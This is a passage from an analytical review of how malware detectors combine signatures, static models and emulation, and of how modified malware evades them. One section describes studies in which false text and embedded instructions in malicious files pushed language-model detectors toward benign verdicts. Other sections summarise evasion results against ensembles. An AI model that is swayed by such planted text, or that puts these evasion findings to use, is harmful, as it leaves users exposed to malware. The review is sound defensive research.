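The gain may be smaller in practice. The test files are newer than the training files, but the researchers collected the rules years after both, so an analyst who wrote a rule after 2018 could already have studied malware in the test set. The researchers also chose the tree model's settings with 300 fragments included, which may have given the combined model a slight advantage. Joyce and colleagues have since added more features, including some for digital certificates and malformed files, so a current model may already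 have some of the information that the fragments supplied in 2018.

The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that the fragments contain new information than the paper's other argument. The paper reports a correlation of about 70% between the fragments and the best standard features, and concludes that the remaining 30% is new. But if the fragments can reproduce 70% of the information in the standard features, the remaining 30% is information that the fragments lack.

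Even a small gain may be worthwhile, since analysts write these rules anyway. However, a rule used as a feature has no effect until somebody retrains the model, whereas a scanner can start blocking new malware as soon as it receives an ordinary signature. The detector's owner could keep the most reliable rules as signatures and use the rest as features.

Gupta and colleagues left robustness out of scope, so their results don't show whether the fragments make evasion harder. A fragment is often just text, which a malware author may be able to change or add without affecting the program.

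The closest robustness test is again about web attacks. Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023), in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, warn that learning the weights may not make a detector robust enough, and add a defence. Suppose an attacker can change an attack so that at most $k$ rules switch on or off. In a linear model, each switch lowers the total by no more than the largest weight, so

$$\text{largest possible drop in } z = k \times \max_j |w_j|$$

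Disabling a rule with a weight of 5 lowers the total by 5, but if that weight is split evenly among five rules, disabling one lowers the total by only 1. Training can therefore penalize the largest weight, which forces the model to base its decision on more rules. The researchers also trained on attacks that a program had modified to get past the firewall.

This improved robustness to such attacks by up to 85% compared with the default configurations. The trained model gave more weight to rules that the modifications rarely affected and to rules that they accidentally triggered. Malware rules might benefit in the same way, but the limit $k$ could be much higher for malware, because a Windows program has far more room for extra content than a web request, which is short and has to remain a working database command.

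### Run the parts in order

Weighting requires the scanner to check all the rules and run the model on every file. A pipeline saves time by stopping once a stage has an answer. If three stages take $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ seconds, and the first two settle shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the files that reach them, the average time per file is

$$C = c_1 + (1-q_1)\,c_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\,c_3$$

A pipeline that stops early only when one part flags a file gives the same verdicts as running every part and flagging the file if any of them does. The order of the parts affects how much computation is needed, but not detection, false alarms or the floor.

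The time savings are smaller than they look because only flagged files skip emulation. In OBELISK, extracting the features for the static model took about 0.26 seconds per file, and emulation took about 8.1 seconds. The version that stopped only at alarms averaged more than four seconds per file, because about half of the test files were benign and nearly all of those went through the emulator. On ordinary computers, where almost all files are benign, the average for programs that aren't on the allowlist would be closer to eight seconds.

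OBELISK's other versions also cleared files with very low scores early, which made them about ten times faster but gave attackers a way to skip the last stage. On unmodified files, early clearing improved detection at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The system caught more malware when fewer files reached the emulator, because the behavior model gave the final verdict and was less accurate than the static one.

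### Train the model on what the rules leave

In a pipeline, the model receives only the files that the rules and allowlist haven't already classified, but developers usually train it on the other files too. In 2025, Ponte and colleagues instead used rules to remove 16,329 malicious files from the training data and an allowlist to remove Windows system files. This reduces the compute needed for training and focuses the training on the kinds of files the model will receive in use.

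At a false-alarm rate of 1%, rules combined with a tree model trained on the remaining files did about as well as a tree model trained on all the files and used without rules. The combination did better on malware collected three months later. However, the two systems differed in both their training data and their use of rules, so the rules themselves may have produced the improvement. Testing this would have required a third system that combined the rules with a model trained on all the files.

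OBELISK allows that comparison because its versions share the same rules. Leaving out the files that the rules and allowlist had settled cut the static model's training set from 100,212 files to 79,319. For the behavior model, the researchers could also leave out files about which the static model was confident. In the most extreme version, this left 3,373 emulator reports for training instead of 67,611. That version still caught about 96% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, close to the best result, and was the fastest to train. Versions with a fully trained behavior model took more than 100 hours, mostly for emulation.

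The good result is weak evidence of how well the behavior model works, since the earlier stages classified nearly all the test files. When Ponte and colleagues used malware modified to get past those stages, the behavior model trained on 3,373 reports stopped almost none of it.

Training a model only on the files that no rule matches also ties it to a particular set of rules. If an owner withdraws a rule because it blocks a popular program, the malware that the rule used to catch will reach a model trained without any examples of it. The owner would have to retrain the model before withdrawing the rule, or accept a gap in detection until the model is retrained.

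## When detectors fail on the same files

Most steps in the usual argument for combining detectors can fail. The argument is that every detector misses some malware and different detectors miss different files, so an attacker has to get past all of them, which is harder than getting past one.

We can safely assume that every detector misses some malware, but different detectors may miss the same files. Two models trained on the same samples, labels and features may make nearly the same mistakes, and some antivirus engines copy one another's labels.

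How many detectors an attacker must evade depends on how the scanner combines their results. If a single alarm is enough to block a file, the attacker must evade them all. In a majority vote of three, evading two is enough, and if all three must agree to block a file, evading one is enough. A pipeline that clears files early, as some versions of OBELISK do, lets the attacker avoid the later stages.

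Evading several detectors may also be no harder than evading one. A single change might fool them all, or the attacker might make a separate change for each detector, if the changes don't interfere with each other. They may well interfere, though, since a change that hides a file from one detector can make it look more suspicious to another.

### Counting shared misses

Suppose two detectors each miss a share $m$ of malware. If their misses are unrelated, both miss $m^2$, so two detectors that each miss 20% have only 4% in common. If they miss exactly the same files, both miss the full 20% and one of them is useless. The correlation $\rho$ measures how far a real pair lies between these cases:

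$$\rho = \frac{\text{share missed by both} - m^2}{m - m^2}$$

Rearranging this gives

$$\text{share missed by both} = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If each detector misses 20% of malware ($m$) and the correlation between their misses ($\rho$) is 0.5, 12% of malware gets past both detectors. The correlation can also be negative if one detector tends to catch what the other misses. With the same 20% miss rate and $\rho = -0.25$, no malware would get past both.

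In the CloudAV test of ten antivirus engines, a single engine missed 40.4% of recent malware on average, and both engines in a pair missed 22.4%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 if we ignore the differences between engines. Even a correlation this low has a large effect across ten engines. If they had missed files independently, all ten would have missed only about one file in 8,600. They all missed 5.6%, probably because some malware was so new or unusual that nobody had a good way to recognise it.

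### Why attacks change the numbers

A correlation measured on ordinary malware is weak evidence of how detectors will perform against malware built to evade them, partly because an attacker can try again. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of files independently, and an attacker generates random variants of a program until one gets through. If each variant is as likely to be missed as ordinary malware, the attacker needs five variants on average to get past one detector and 25 to get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, the average falls to about eight for both. A second detector therefore increases the number of attempts needed, but a joint detection rate of 96% doesn't mean that 96% of attackers fail.

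Attackers can also choose variants deliberately. Two models may both have learned that a certain kind of content is common in harmless programs. If ordinary malware rarely contains that content, this shared weakness barely affects $\rho$ and appears only when someone adds the content to malware on purpose.

Researchers therefore test for transfer, which is when malware modified to evade one detector also evades another. The case for combining detectors depends on them failing on different files. A transfer test comes close to measuring this, although the result also depends on the attack.

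### Three detectors and a vote

Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, chose three detectors that examine Windows files in very different ways. MalConv reads raw bytes. A random forest, a vote among many decision trees, uses statistics from the EMBER feature set. The third, ssdeep, compares each file's fuzzy hash with those of known files.

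The researchers used one tool to rewrite or move program instructions in ways meant to preserve what the program does. They modified each file to fool one detector, then tested the modified file on all three. The table shows the detection rates before and after modification.

| Attack aimed at | MalConv | Random forest | Fuzzy hash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MalConv | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
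| Random forest | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| Fuzzy hash | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

Each attack was most effective against the detector it targeted. The rows cover different sets of files because the tool couldn't process all of them, and the number of malicious files ranges from 1,148 to 2,765. The fuzzy hash's 100% was guaranteed because its database already contained the files that the researchers later modified. Its results show whether a modified file still resembles a known original, and that resemblance doesn't help a scanner that has never seen the original.

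MalConv's counts are identical before and after the attack on the random forest, but its detection rate on a subset of the same files rose from 75.7% to 89.3%. Both results can be right only if changes in its results on the other files exactly offset those on the subset, for both malicious and benign files. More likely, one of the tables contains a mistake.

The researchers next combined the detectors into an ensemble, which gives a joint verdict. They tested it on the 606 malicious and 101 benign files that the tool had processed for all three attacks.

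| | One alarm is enough | Two of three must agree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unmodified malware | 100% | 94.4% |
| Attack aimed at MalConv | 98.7% | 76.4% |
| Attack aimed at random forest | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| Attack aimed at fuzzy hash | 99.5% | 54.3% |
| False alarms on unmodified files | 39.6% | 1.0% |

Flagging a file when any one detector raised an alarm caught nearly all the modified malware, but it also flagged 40 of the 101 benign files, mostly because of the random forest. Majority voting produced only one false alarm, but its detection rate depended heavily on which detector the attacker had chosen.

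Much of the variation comes from the fuzzy hash. It always flags unmodified malware, so a majority needs only one of the two models to agree. When an attack makes the hash miss a file, both models must flag it, and each misses many files. The 54.3% is approximate at best, because the paper also reports that requiring all three detectors to agree caught 48.2% of these files. That is impossible, since the hash alone caught only 10.4%.

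The counts for the attack on MalConv are consistent, and they show that two detectors can miss many more of the same files while the correlation between their misses stays close to zero. On the 606 unmodified malware files, MalConv and the random forest shared 34 misses, slightly fewer than the 40 expected if their misses were independent. The attack raised MalConv's misses from 147 to 365 and the forest's from 165 to 231. The published totals imply that shared misses roughly quadrupled, to between 134 and 143, and independence would give 139.

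Salman and colleagues also submitted the original and modified files to VirusTotal. The share of engines that flagged the malware fell markedly, but few malicious files were flagged by less than half of the engines. The researchers took this as support for majority voting. The result is less reassuring for someone whose computer runs one engine, because that engine may be among those that stopped detecting the file.

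A further experiment tested whether heavy modification leaves traces. A model trained to tell modified files from originals detected more than 99% of the files with moved code and 71% of those with replaced instructions. Among the files built to fool the hash, it detected all of the 20 most heavily changed and 11 of the 20 least changed. This suggests that an attacker who has to make more changes is easier to catch, but the model was trained on output from the same tool, and another tool might leave different traces.

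### More transfer than expected

In another version of the paper, Salman and colleagues claim only that attacks generally fail to transfer between detectors that use different features. Two studies from 2026 found considerably more transfer, though neither repeated the experiment exactly.

The larger study, *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), covers Android apps. It combined seven kinds of model with three feature sets and two training periods, then tested every pairing of a practice detector, which the attacker could try files on, with a target detector. The attack added code from harmless apps. The table shows how often a file that fooled the practice detector also fooled the target, and how often the attack succeeded if the attacker could submit up to 20 versions and see each verdict.

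| How the detectors differ | Direct transfer | With up to 20 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training samples only | 59% | 97% |
| Type of model | 45% | 87% |
| Features | 43% | 79% |
| Model, features and training period | 41% | 73% |

The test used only malware that every detector had caught before modification, so every miss resulted from the modification. Variety helped the defender by reducing direct transfer from 59% to 41%. That is still far more than in the Windows study, where the attack on MalConv lowered the random forest's detection rate by about three points.

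The difference may come from how varied the detectors were. All three Android feature sets describe properties such as permissions and the system functions an app calls. One is a subset of another, and the third builds on it. They have much more in common than raw bytes and block hashes do. The kind of attack matters too, since adding code from a harmless app can change many of these features at once.

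The results with 20 attempts also weaken the argument for combining, because what an attack learns from one detector can help it evade another even when the files themselves don't transfer. The attack had learned from the practice detector which changes tended to work, and yes-or-no verdicts were enough for it to adapt to the new one.

In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest with test examples altered to fool a neural network. A simple one-step attack caused errors on up to 52.9% of the examples, while a more careful ten-step attack reached only 45.2%. The researchers think the more careful attack was fitted too closely to the neural network. That may be right, but the ten-step attack's changes were also about 21% smaller, which could account for some of the gap.

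This is weak evidence about real malware. The attacks changed lists of 30 numbers and never produced a working file, and the network was trained on the forest's classifications. The error rates are also inflated, because the forest had already misclassified 11.8% of the unmodified examples.

Transfer can also be far stronger in one direction than in the other. In *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (2025), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues tested detectors that look for malware in network traffic. On one dataset, changes built against a decision tree fooled a logistic regression, a simple linear model, only 4% of the time, but changes built against the logistic regression fooled the decision tree 82% of the time. They also had a 96% success rate against an ensemble that had learned how to combine several models.

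A correlation doesn't show this difference, because it is the same whichever detector comes first. A defender who had tested only the attacks on the tree might have concluded that the two models would work very well together.

### Attackers can combine too

Attackers can use variety much as defenders do. In *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023), Kozák and Jureček tested pairs drawn from five programs that modify malware. If a file was still detected after the first program changed it, they passed it to the second. They started with 2,000 malicious files and tested the results on leading antivirus products through VirusTotal. They reported results for nine of the ten products they had picked, because two from the same company gave identical results.

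The best pair of programs evaded detection 15.9% of the time on average, from 3.1% against the strongest product to 44.8% against the weakest. The better program in that pair averaged about 11.7% when run once and 12.9% when run twice, so most of the gain came from using a different program rather than from having a second try. The paper also reports a 627% improvement, measured against the pair's weaker program, which evaded the products only about 2% of the time.

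The average treats each product separately and doesn't show how many files would have evaded all nine. When one product missed a file, the other eight may have detected it. The test also covered only static scans, and Kozák and Jureček didn't check whether the modified files still ran. If some of the files counted as successes were broken, the real evasion rate would be lower.

An attacker who expects an ensemble can also practise on several models and keep the changes that work on most of them. In some cases the attacker can simply treat the ensemble as a single detector and respond to its final verdict. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested 12 detectors against 15 attacks on five security datasets, including two of malware. They concluded that ordinary ensembles are not guaranteed to be more robust than single models, and that an adaptive attacker can easily defeat a simple ensemble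 defence.

### Training an ensemble as a game

NashAE, the system that Zhuang and colleagues propose, is a reply to attackers of this kind. It combines four models, including the logistic regression and the decision tree, and gives each a weight in the final verdict. A simulated attacker has several ways to modify malicious traffic and gives each of those a weight as well. If $w_e$ stands for the ensemble's weights, $w_a$ for the attacker's, and $g$ for the share of attacks that succeed, the training problem is

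$$\min_{w_e}\,\max_{w_a}\; g(w_e, w_a)$$

The attacker and defender take turns. The attacker looks for the mixture that succeeds most often, and the defender looks for the weights that do best against it. The procedure settled after about 15 rounds near a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing only its own weights.

The simulated attacker can't see inside the detector and has to practise on a substitute, but it learns how well its attacks work. It also has to keep the traffic valid, so it can't, for example, change features that come from the victim's replies. The researchers enforced these limits on the features and acknowledge that modifying real traffic would be a more realistic test.

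NashAE detected about 80% of the modified traffic on one dataset and more than 75% on the other when the attacker kept adapting. Omni, an earlier ensemble, detected over 80% on the first dataset when the mixture of attacks was fixed, but only 22% when the attacker could adapt. Omni's drop is a good reason to distrust robustness tests in which the attacker never adapts.

The paper's abstract claims a detection rate 58% higher than advanced methods, which matches the gap between NashAE and Omni. NashRL, another game-based method, was only about 2.5 points behind NashAE on the same dataset, although it did much worse on the other. It is also unclear how much the training reduces performance on ordinary traffic, because NashAE's published scores there appear to contain a copying error. They match, to four decimal places, the scores of one standard ensemble on the first dataset and a different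 one on the second.

An equilibrium accounts only for the attacks modeled in the game. McFadden and colleagues found a similar limit on Android, where training on modified malware helped less as attackers became able to make kinds of changes that the defender hadn't trained on.

Game-based training doesn't require an ensemble either. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked a single random forest and retrained it on the results. Ordinary detectors and detectors retrained only once let through up to 90% of the modified malware. Repeated retraining reduced this to between 0% and 1.89% for the three malware families tested. The attacks in training and testing came from the same program, one of the two in Kozák and Jureček's best pair, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. Still, it suggests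 that some of the robustness of a game-trained ensemble may come from the repeated training rather than from having several models.

### A language model as another detector

A language model that explains what code does seems a promising addition, because it works so differently from a detector that counts byte values. VirusTotal's Code Insight already uses a language model to summarise pieces of code for malware investigators, and Microsoft offers something similar in Defender.

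Detectors based on language models may differ less from static models than they appear to. A large program doesn't fit into a language model's input, so most systems extract text, headers and lists of imported functions and give the model those. Static models use much of the same information and have the same trouble with malware that unpacks itself only when it runs. Vendors that build on the same commercial language model could also miss the same malware.

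*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 50 malicious Windows programs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 as malicious, and Windows Defender detected 39. Gemini missed 15 and Defender missed 11, but we can't tell from these totals whether the two would work well together, because the number of programs both missed could be anywhere from 0 to 11.

The researchers then added false text to the files to make the programs seem legitimate. Gemini changed its verdict to benign for 30 of the 35 programs it had called malicious. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, but they often gave the files lower severity ratings or reported less confidence. Instructions telling Gemini what to answer didn't work on any of the 35 files, so a model that doesn't follow inserted commands can still be misled by a false description.

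The same modified files also got past Windows Defender in 10 of the 39 cases. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the change in the files' structure, since Defender wasn't interpreting the text. The two detectors could therefore fail on the same file for unrelated reasons, and comparing how they work wouldn't have predicted this.

At least one malware author has tried something like this. Choi and colleagues cite Skynet, a sample documented by the security firm Check Point in 2025, which contained instructions addressed to language models. The attempt failed because the instructions were recognisable as an attack. A single sample doesn't show that such malware is common or that it works outside a laboratory.

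A prompt instructing Gemini to verify claims in the file roughly halved the number of benign verdicts, but 15 of the 35 programs still passed as benign. It is safer to let the language model raise alarms but never cancel those of other detectors. An attacker who deceives it then avoids only its alarms, and the signatures and other models still apply. But the language model then can't clear up false alarms, which is one of the more attractive reasons to use it.

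## Tests of combined detectors against modified malware

Researchers usually test modified malware against single models, but real scanners combine models with signatures and may also run the file. The group that built SLIFER and OBELISK is one of the few that have attacked systems that do all three. Its attacks add harmless content to a malicious file until a model's score drops.

### Adding harmless content

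The attack copies data from harmless programs into the malware, either as extra sections (the blocks that make up most of a program file) or at the end of the file. The added data never runs and the malware keeps its own instructions, so it should still work.

A static model takes its features from the whole file, including the parts that never run. If harmless additions make up three quarters of the file, they also account for three quarters of the byte counts. The score may then fall below the detection threshold, even though the malicious part hasn't changed.

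An automatic search chooses the additions based on a model's responses to them. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) presents this attack as an improvement on methods that made random changes and sometimes had to run the malware in a sandbox after each change to check that it still worked. The search can skip that check because the added content never runs. It can succeed even if the detector returns only a verdict, without a score.

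The weakness affects more than one model. Bettaieb (2025) compared several kinds of static features and found that they detected malware well, even in packed files (compressed or encrypted programs that unpack themselves when they run), but that simple static attacks could fool them. Retraining on modified malware sometimes made the results worse when the training attacks covered too few of the possible changes.

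### SLIFER on ordinary malware

SLIFER first checks a file against its public rules, then runs MalConv, then a tree model that uses EMBER features, and finally Nebula, a dynamic model that scores an emulator's record of the program's behavior. Ponte and colleagues used pretrained versions of all three models from earlier projects. The table shows how SLIFER and its parts performed on 17,500 malicious and 10,000 benign files.

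| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signatures | 34% | 0.9% |
| MalConv | 74% | 4.8% |
| Tree model | 75% | 0.3% |
| Dynamic model | 41% | 0.8% |
| Pipeline without dynamic analysis | 88% | 5.8% |
| Complete pipeline | 89% | 6.4% |

The combined detector's false alarm rate nearly equals the sum of its four parts' rates, which is 6.8%, as one would expect when any part can flag a file. MalConv accounts for most of that sum. Dynamic analysis, by far the slowest stage, raised detection by one percentage point.

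The pipeline caught 14 points more malware than the tree model but raised more than twenty times as many false alarms. Ponte and colleagues therefore compared the two again after retuning the pipeline's thresholds on half of the files and giving the tree model a threshold with a similar false-alarm rate. On the other half, the tree model caught 95% of the malware with a 7.1% false-alarm rate, and the pipeline caught 92% with a 6.1% rate. So on ordinary malware, the pipeline had no clear advantage over the tree model, its best component. Combining the components would be easier to justify if it made the detector harder to evade.

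### 388 files that beat the strongest model

To test this, Ponte and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew that the pipeline contained the tree model, its strongest static detector, and who developed the attack against that model alone. They started with 1,000 malicious files that the tree model detected. The attack added sections from harmless programs to these files, producing 388 modified files that the model missed.

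The researchers then scanned the 388 files with SLIFER. The complete pipeline caught 86% of them, compared with 76% without dynamic analysis and 71% without signatures. Ponte and colleagues concluded that signatures contributed more to robustness than dynamic analysis. They called this counter-intuitive, because content that never runs shouldn't affect a model based on a program's behavior.

Of the original 1,000 files, the tree model alone would have missed 388 after the attack, while the pipeline missed about 54. Part of this improvement may come from the pipeline's higher false-alarm rate. With a threshold that allowed 7% false alarms, the tree model might have caught many of the 388 files by itself. The published results don't include that comparison.

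They also don't show how much MalConv contributed, but the other numbers limit the possible range. Signatures alone caught 15% of the files, and dynamic analysis alone caught another 10%. This leaves 61%, which either MalConv or both of the other two detected. The dynamic model detected only 45% of the files, including the 10% that it alone caught, so its overlap with signatures can account for at most 35 of those 61 points. MalConv must therefore have caught between 26% and 61% of the files. At the upper end, adding MalConv as a second static model would have improved robustness more than signatures and dynamic analysis together.

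### When the emulator fails

The emulator often crashed or couldn't process a file. SLIFER normally treats such files as benign, but Ponte and colleagues also published results that count such failures as malicious. The difference between the two results shows how many files ended in a failure:

| | Caught | Analysis failed | Judged benign | Caught if failures count as malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
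| Complete pipeline | 86% | 7% | 7% | 93% |
| Without dynamic analysis | 76% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 18% | 11% | 89% |

Counting failures as malicious reverses the order, making dynamic analysis more important than signatures. Removing dynamic analysis lowers detection by 17 points, compared with 4 for signatures.

The table also shows that without the signatures, another 15% of the files got through. The emulator had failed on most of these (11% of all files), and the dynamic model had examined and wrongly cleared the rest (4%). In this test, the signatures' main advantage over dynamic analysis was that they could scan every file.

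Counting failures as malicious overstates the contribution of dynamic analysis, because files it never analyzed count as detections. Leaving failed files out, as Ponte and colleagues later did with OBELISK, has a similar effect. SLIFER's detection rates would then be about 92% for the complete pipeline, 76% without dynamic analysis and 87% without signatures, so dynamic analysis would again seem more important than signatures.

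A scanner has to give a verdict on every file, including those it fails to analyze. Treating all of SLIFER's failures as malicious would be impractical, because the emulator also failed on a lot of harmless software. That policy would have raised the false-alarm rate from 6.4% to 26% on the files in the first table, and from 4.1% to 38% on an older collection of 5,000 malicious and about 3,500 benign files.

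The original ranking is therefore right for SLIFER as its designers would run it, but it depends on an unreliable emulator. A better emulator or a full sandbox might analyze the files that this one couldn't and catch some of them with fewer false alarms, so the test isn't evidence that signatures are generally a better defence than dynamic analysis.

The attack also had little effect on the dynamic model, but this stage was already weak. Before modification, the model caught 47% of the 388 files and the emulator failed on another 35%. Afterwards, the figures were 45% and 34%.

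Even these small changes may have little to do with the added content. Ponte and colleagues found that some programs got a different score each time the emulator ran them, for example because they read the current time. The emulator also seemed to rename files, which changes the record produced by a program that looks up its own name. Five files that had originally caused failures ran successfully after modification.

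The researchers acknowledge a more serious drawback of treating failures as benign. An attacker who can make the emulator fail gets past the last stage without fooling the dynamic model. The researchers suggest leaving the verdict on such files to models that can read any file, such as MalConv, and clearing a file only if those models are confident it is harmless.

### Other versions of the test

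The ranking was also fairly close, since 15 and 10 points amount to about 58 and 39 files. Ponte and colleagues repeated the attack with harmless content at the end of each file instead of in new sections. This version evaded the tree model more often, which they attribute to the file headers staying unchanged, and produced 469 modified files. They also tested both sets of files with the retuned thresholds. The next table shows how many percentage points of detection the pipeline lost without signatures or without dynamic analysis.

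| Where the attack added content | Signatures, failures benign | Dynamic, failures benign | Signatures, failures malicious | Dynamic, failures malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New sections | 15 | 10 | 4 | 17 |
| New sections, retuned thresholds | 9 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| End of file | 10 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| End of file, retuned thresholds | 8 | 9 | 1 | 15 |

When failures were counted as benign, signatures did slightly better than dynamic analysis in three of the four tests and slightly worse in the other. When failures were counted as malicious, dynamic analysis did much better in all four.

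Retuning raised the complete pipeline's detection rate by two percentage points for both attacks, to 88% and 89%. This gain probably wouldn't last, because the attack stopped modifying a file as soon as the tree model's score fell below its original threshold of 0.82. Retuning lowered that threshold to 0.44, so files that had only just evaded the model would be caught again, but an attacker who faced the lower threshold from the start would have kept modifying them. Ponte and colleagues didn't rerun the attack with the new threshold.

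### Why the rules still matched

Adding content to a malware file leaves its original text and code in place, so a signature that requires only the presence of distinctive pieces of that text or code will still match.

The additions can also make a rule match for the first time, as happened with 20 of the 388 files with new sections. In one case, a component that normally appears once in a program appeared several times because the attack had copied it from several donors. Other harmless donors were built with tools also popular with malware authors, so their sections contained traces that a rule matches. One donor may not have been harmless, and the attack seems to have copied something malicious from it.

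Ponte and colleagues emphasise these accidental matches when they explain why signatures helped, but patterns that survived the attack account for about two thirds of the signatures' unique contribution. About 58 files were caught only by signatures, and the rules newly detected only 20 files, so at least 38 of the 58 must have matched a rule before the attack as well. The share could be higher, since other parts of the pipeline may also have caught some of the 20.

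The test that added content to the end of the file supports this. Every rule that matched the modified files had also matched the originals, but removing signatures still lowered detection by 10 points.

Accidental matches are also a less dependable defence. A rule that matches a legitimate developer's tool has in a sense raised a false alarm, which happens to be useful because the rest of the file is malicious. If a scanner's owner removes such rules to avoid flagging harmless programs, the extra protection is lost, while rules that recognise the malware itself can stay.

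### Rules that apply only to small files

Some rules stop matching when a file grows. The pancake-timer rule, for instance, applies only to files under two megabytes. If somebody added enough meaningless data to the timer, the rule would no longer match, even though the file would still contain the alarm text and the menu text.

Rule writers include file-size limits to avoid false alarms. These limits work well on ordinary malware, which tends to be smaller than legitimate software, but an attacker can easily change a file's size. In the test that added content to the end of files, two modified files escaped the signature stage even though their originals had matched. All three rules involved had size limits.

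Two out of 469 is very few, but the attack didn't try to exceed any limit, and its search favoured small additions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who knew about the limits would succeed. A defender can look for these rules in advance, since the limit is written in the condition. Removing the limit may bring back the false alarms it was meant to prevent, so the rule's owner would have to test the changed rule on large harmless programs.

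### Adding rules and removing training data

SLIFER's models were trained on all kinds of malware, including files that the rules would have caught first. In their 2025 study, Ponte and colleagues trained models only on files that the rules did not flag, partly because they suspected that a model trained on the other files might learn misleading patterns that attackers could exploit.

Their main collection contained 76,506 malicious and 41,952 benign files. They held back a tenth for testing and trained on the rest. A later test set had 17,500 malicious and 10,000 benign files. Most of the training malware dated from January 2022 and the later malware from April 2022.

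The public rules caught more of the later malware (34%) than of the current malware (23%), but this doesn't show that they were especially good at recognising future malware. SLIFER's rules came from the same five repositories, which Ponte and colleagues had collected as late as November 2023, so the rule writers had probably had more than a year to study malware from April 2022.

The researchers used a tree model and a support vector machine, which draws a smooth boundary between malicious and benign files, for the learned part. They trained one version of each model on all the files and used it alone. They trained another version on the remaining files, used it with the rules and allowlist, and compared the two.

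They then attacked all four systems with harmless sections from two sources, Windows utilities and programs from the software collection Chocolatey. Each system had a false-alarm rate of 1%. The results appear as curves, which show trends better than exact detection rates. The combined systems tended to be more robust than the models alone, whichever source the sections came from. Later malware was easier to disguise than current malware, partly because the models detected it less well to begin with.

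Adding more content from Chocolatey eventually made the combined systems detect more of the modified malware. The researchers traced this to a single harmless program that the attack could use only in the tests with larger additions. Fragments of this program always triggered one rule. The rule had an exception for the program itself, but the exception no longer applied once the fragments were inside another file.

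An attacker couldn't have predicted this match just by scanning the harmless program. But the match was luck, and with different donors the larger additions might not have helped the defender. The results with content from Windows utilities are better evidence for the rules, because the researchers attribute the robustness there to rules that still matched the malware after modification.

Rules may also make the search harder. A model's score can fall gradually, and the attack can use each drop to guide its search. A rule's output doesn't change until the rule stops matching, and adding content usually won't stop it from matching. The researchers say that the combined system's decisions are harder for the attack to explore, which fits this explanation.

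As in the comparison on ordinary malware, the researchers added rules and reduced the training data at the same time, so the study can't show which change improved robustness. The rules are the more likely cause, since the researchers saw them match modified files, and training on less data did not improve robustness in the group's later tests of OBELISK.

The models' thresholds may also have differed. If the 1% limit on false alarms applied to each combined system as a whole, the rules' own false alarms would have forced a much stricter threshold on its model, which should have made the model easier to evade. The combined systems' advantage would then be more impressive, because the rules would have had to make up for a weaker model.

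### Attacks that change more than the size

Both studies tested attacks that add content but leave the original malware in place, which makes them unusually easy for signatures to detect. Files can also be modified in other ways. Lobascio and Andresini (2025) mention a large study of five published methods, in which this attack was the only one that didn't require knowledge of the model's internals.

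Attacks that rewrite the malware itself could evade signatures much more often. The fuzzy hash that Salman and colleagues tested missed most files after an attack of this kind. YARA rules work differently from fuzzy hashes, but a rule that matches a particular sequence of instructions could also fail if the attack changes that sequence. Rules that match text or data might survive. Neither study by Ponte and colleagues measured how well signatures resist rewriting.

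The attacks were also purely static, and none tried to crash or detect the emulator or change what the malware did while it was being monitored. Ponte and colleagues explain that working public tools existed for attacking static models but not dynamic ones. The 2025 study had no dynamic stage. SLIFER's dynamic stage did poorly even without attacks aimed at it, and such attacks would presumably have made it do worse.

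Finally, the attacks were not designed to avoid the rules. In the SLIFER test, the search responded only to the tree model, so it got no feedback when the content it added matched a rule. But the rules came from public repositories, and an attacker who had read them could leave out the matching content.

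## Guarantees against added content

Most rules kept matching in those tests because the attacks only added content. For some detectors, this is predictable without a test. A detector is monotone if adding content to a file never lowers its score. If file $x'$ contains everything that file $x$ contains, then

$$f(x') \ge f(x)$$

where $f$ is a model's score or, for a rule, 1 for a match and 0 for no match. An attacker who can only add content can't turn a monotone detector's alarm into a miss, however much they add.

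A file "contains everything" in the original only if the original's pieces stay whole. If somebody inserts a letter into the middle of "Flip the pancake now", the file grows but no longer contains that sentence.

A rule that only checks for the presence of certain patterns is monotone, because a pattern in the original file is still there in the larger one. Combining such rules with "any", "all" or "at least three of these" keeps the property, since every rule that matched the original still matches. The ransomware rule that Gupta and colleagues split into 20 fragments sorts its patterns into four groups and requires a minimum number from each. It also checks that the file begins with the two-byte mark of a Windows program, which an attacker can't move without breaking the program.

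### Conditions that break the guarantee

Other common conditions aren't monotone:

| Condition or component | Monotone? | What added content can do |
|---|---|---|
| At least three copies of a pattern | Yes | Only raise the count |
| Exactly three copies of a pattern | No | Supply a fourth copy |
| File smaller than 2 MB | No | Push the file over the limit |
| A certain pattern is absent | No | Supply that pattern |
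| Hash allowlist | No, but only on paper | Produce an approved program, which is no use to an attacker |
| Model that gives credit for harmless-looking content | No | Lower the score |

Size limits have already failed in two of the 469 files with content added at the end. "Absent" conditions are riskier because the rule contains the text that disables it. Suppose the author of the pancake-timer rule adds "and not" followed by the name of a legitimate breakfast app, to avoid flagging that app. Any timer that contains the name will then evade the rule.

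An allowlist can violate the definition without helping an attacker. An antivirus program may store pieces of malware in its database, so a rule matches the program and the scanner's owner puts it on the allowlist. A piece of malware then raises an alarm by itself, but the larger program that contains it doesn't. To exploit this, an attacker would have to make the modified malware identical to the approved program or give it the same hash, and a modern hash function makes the latter practically impossible.

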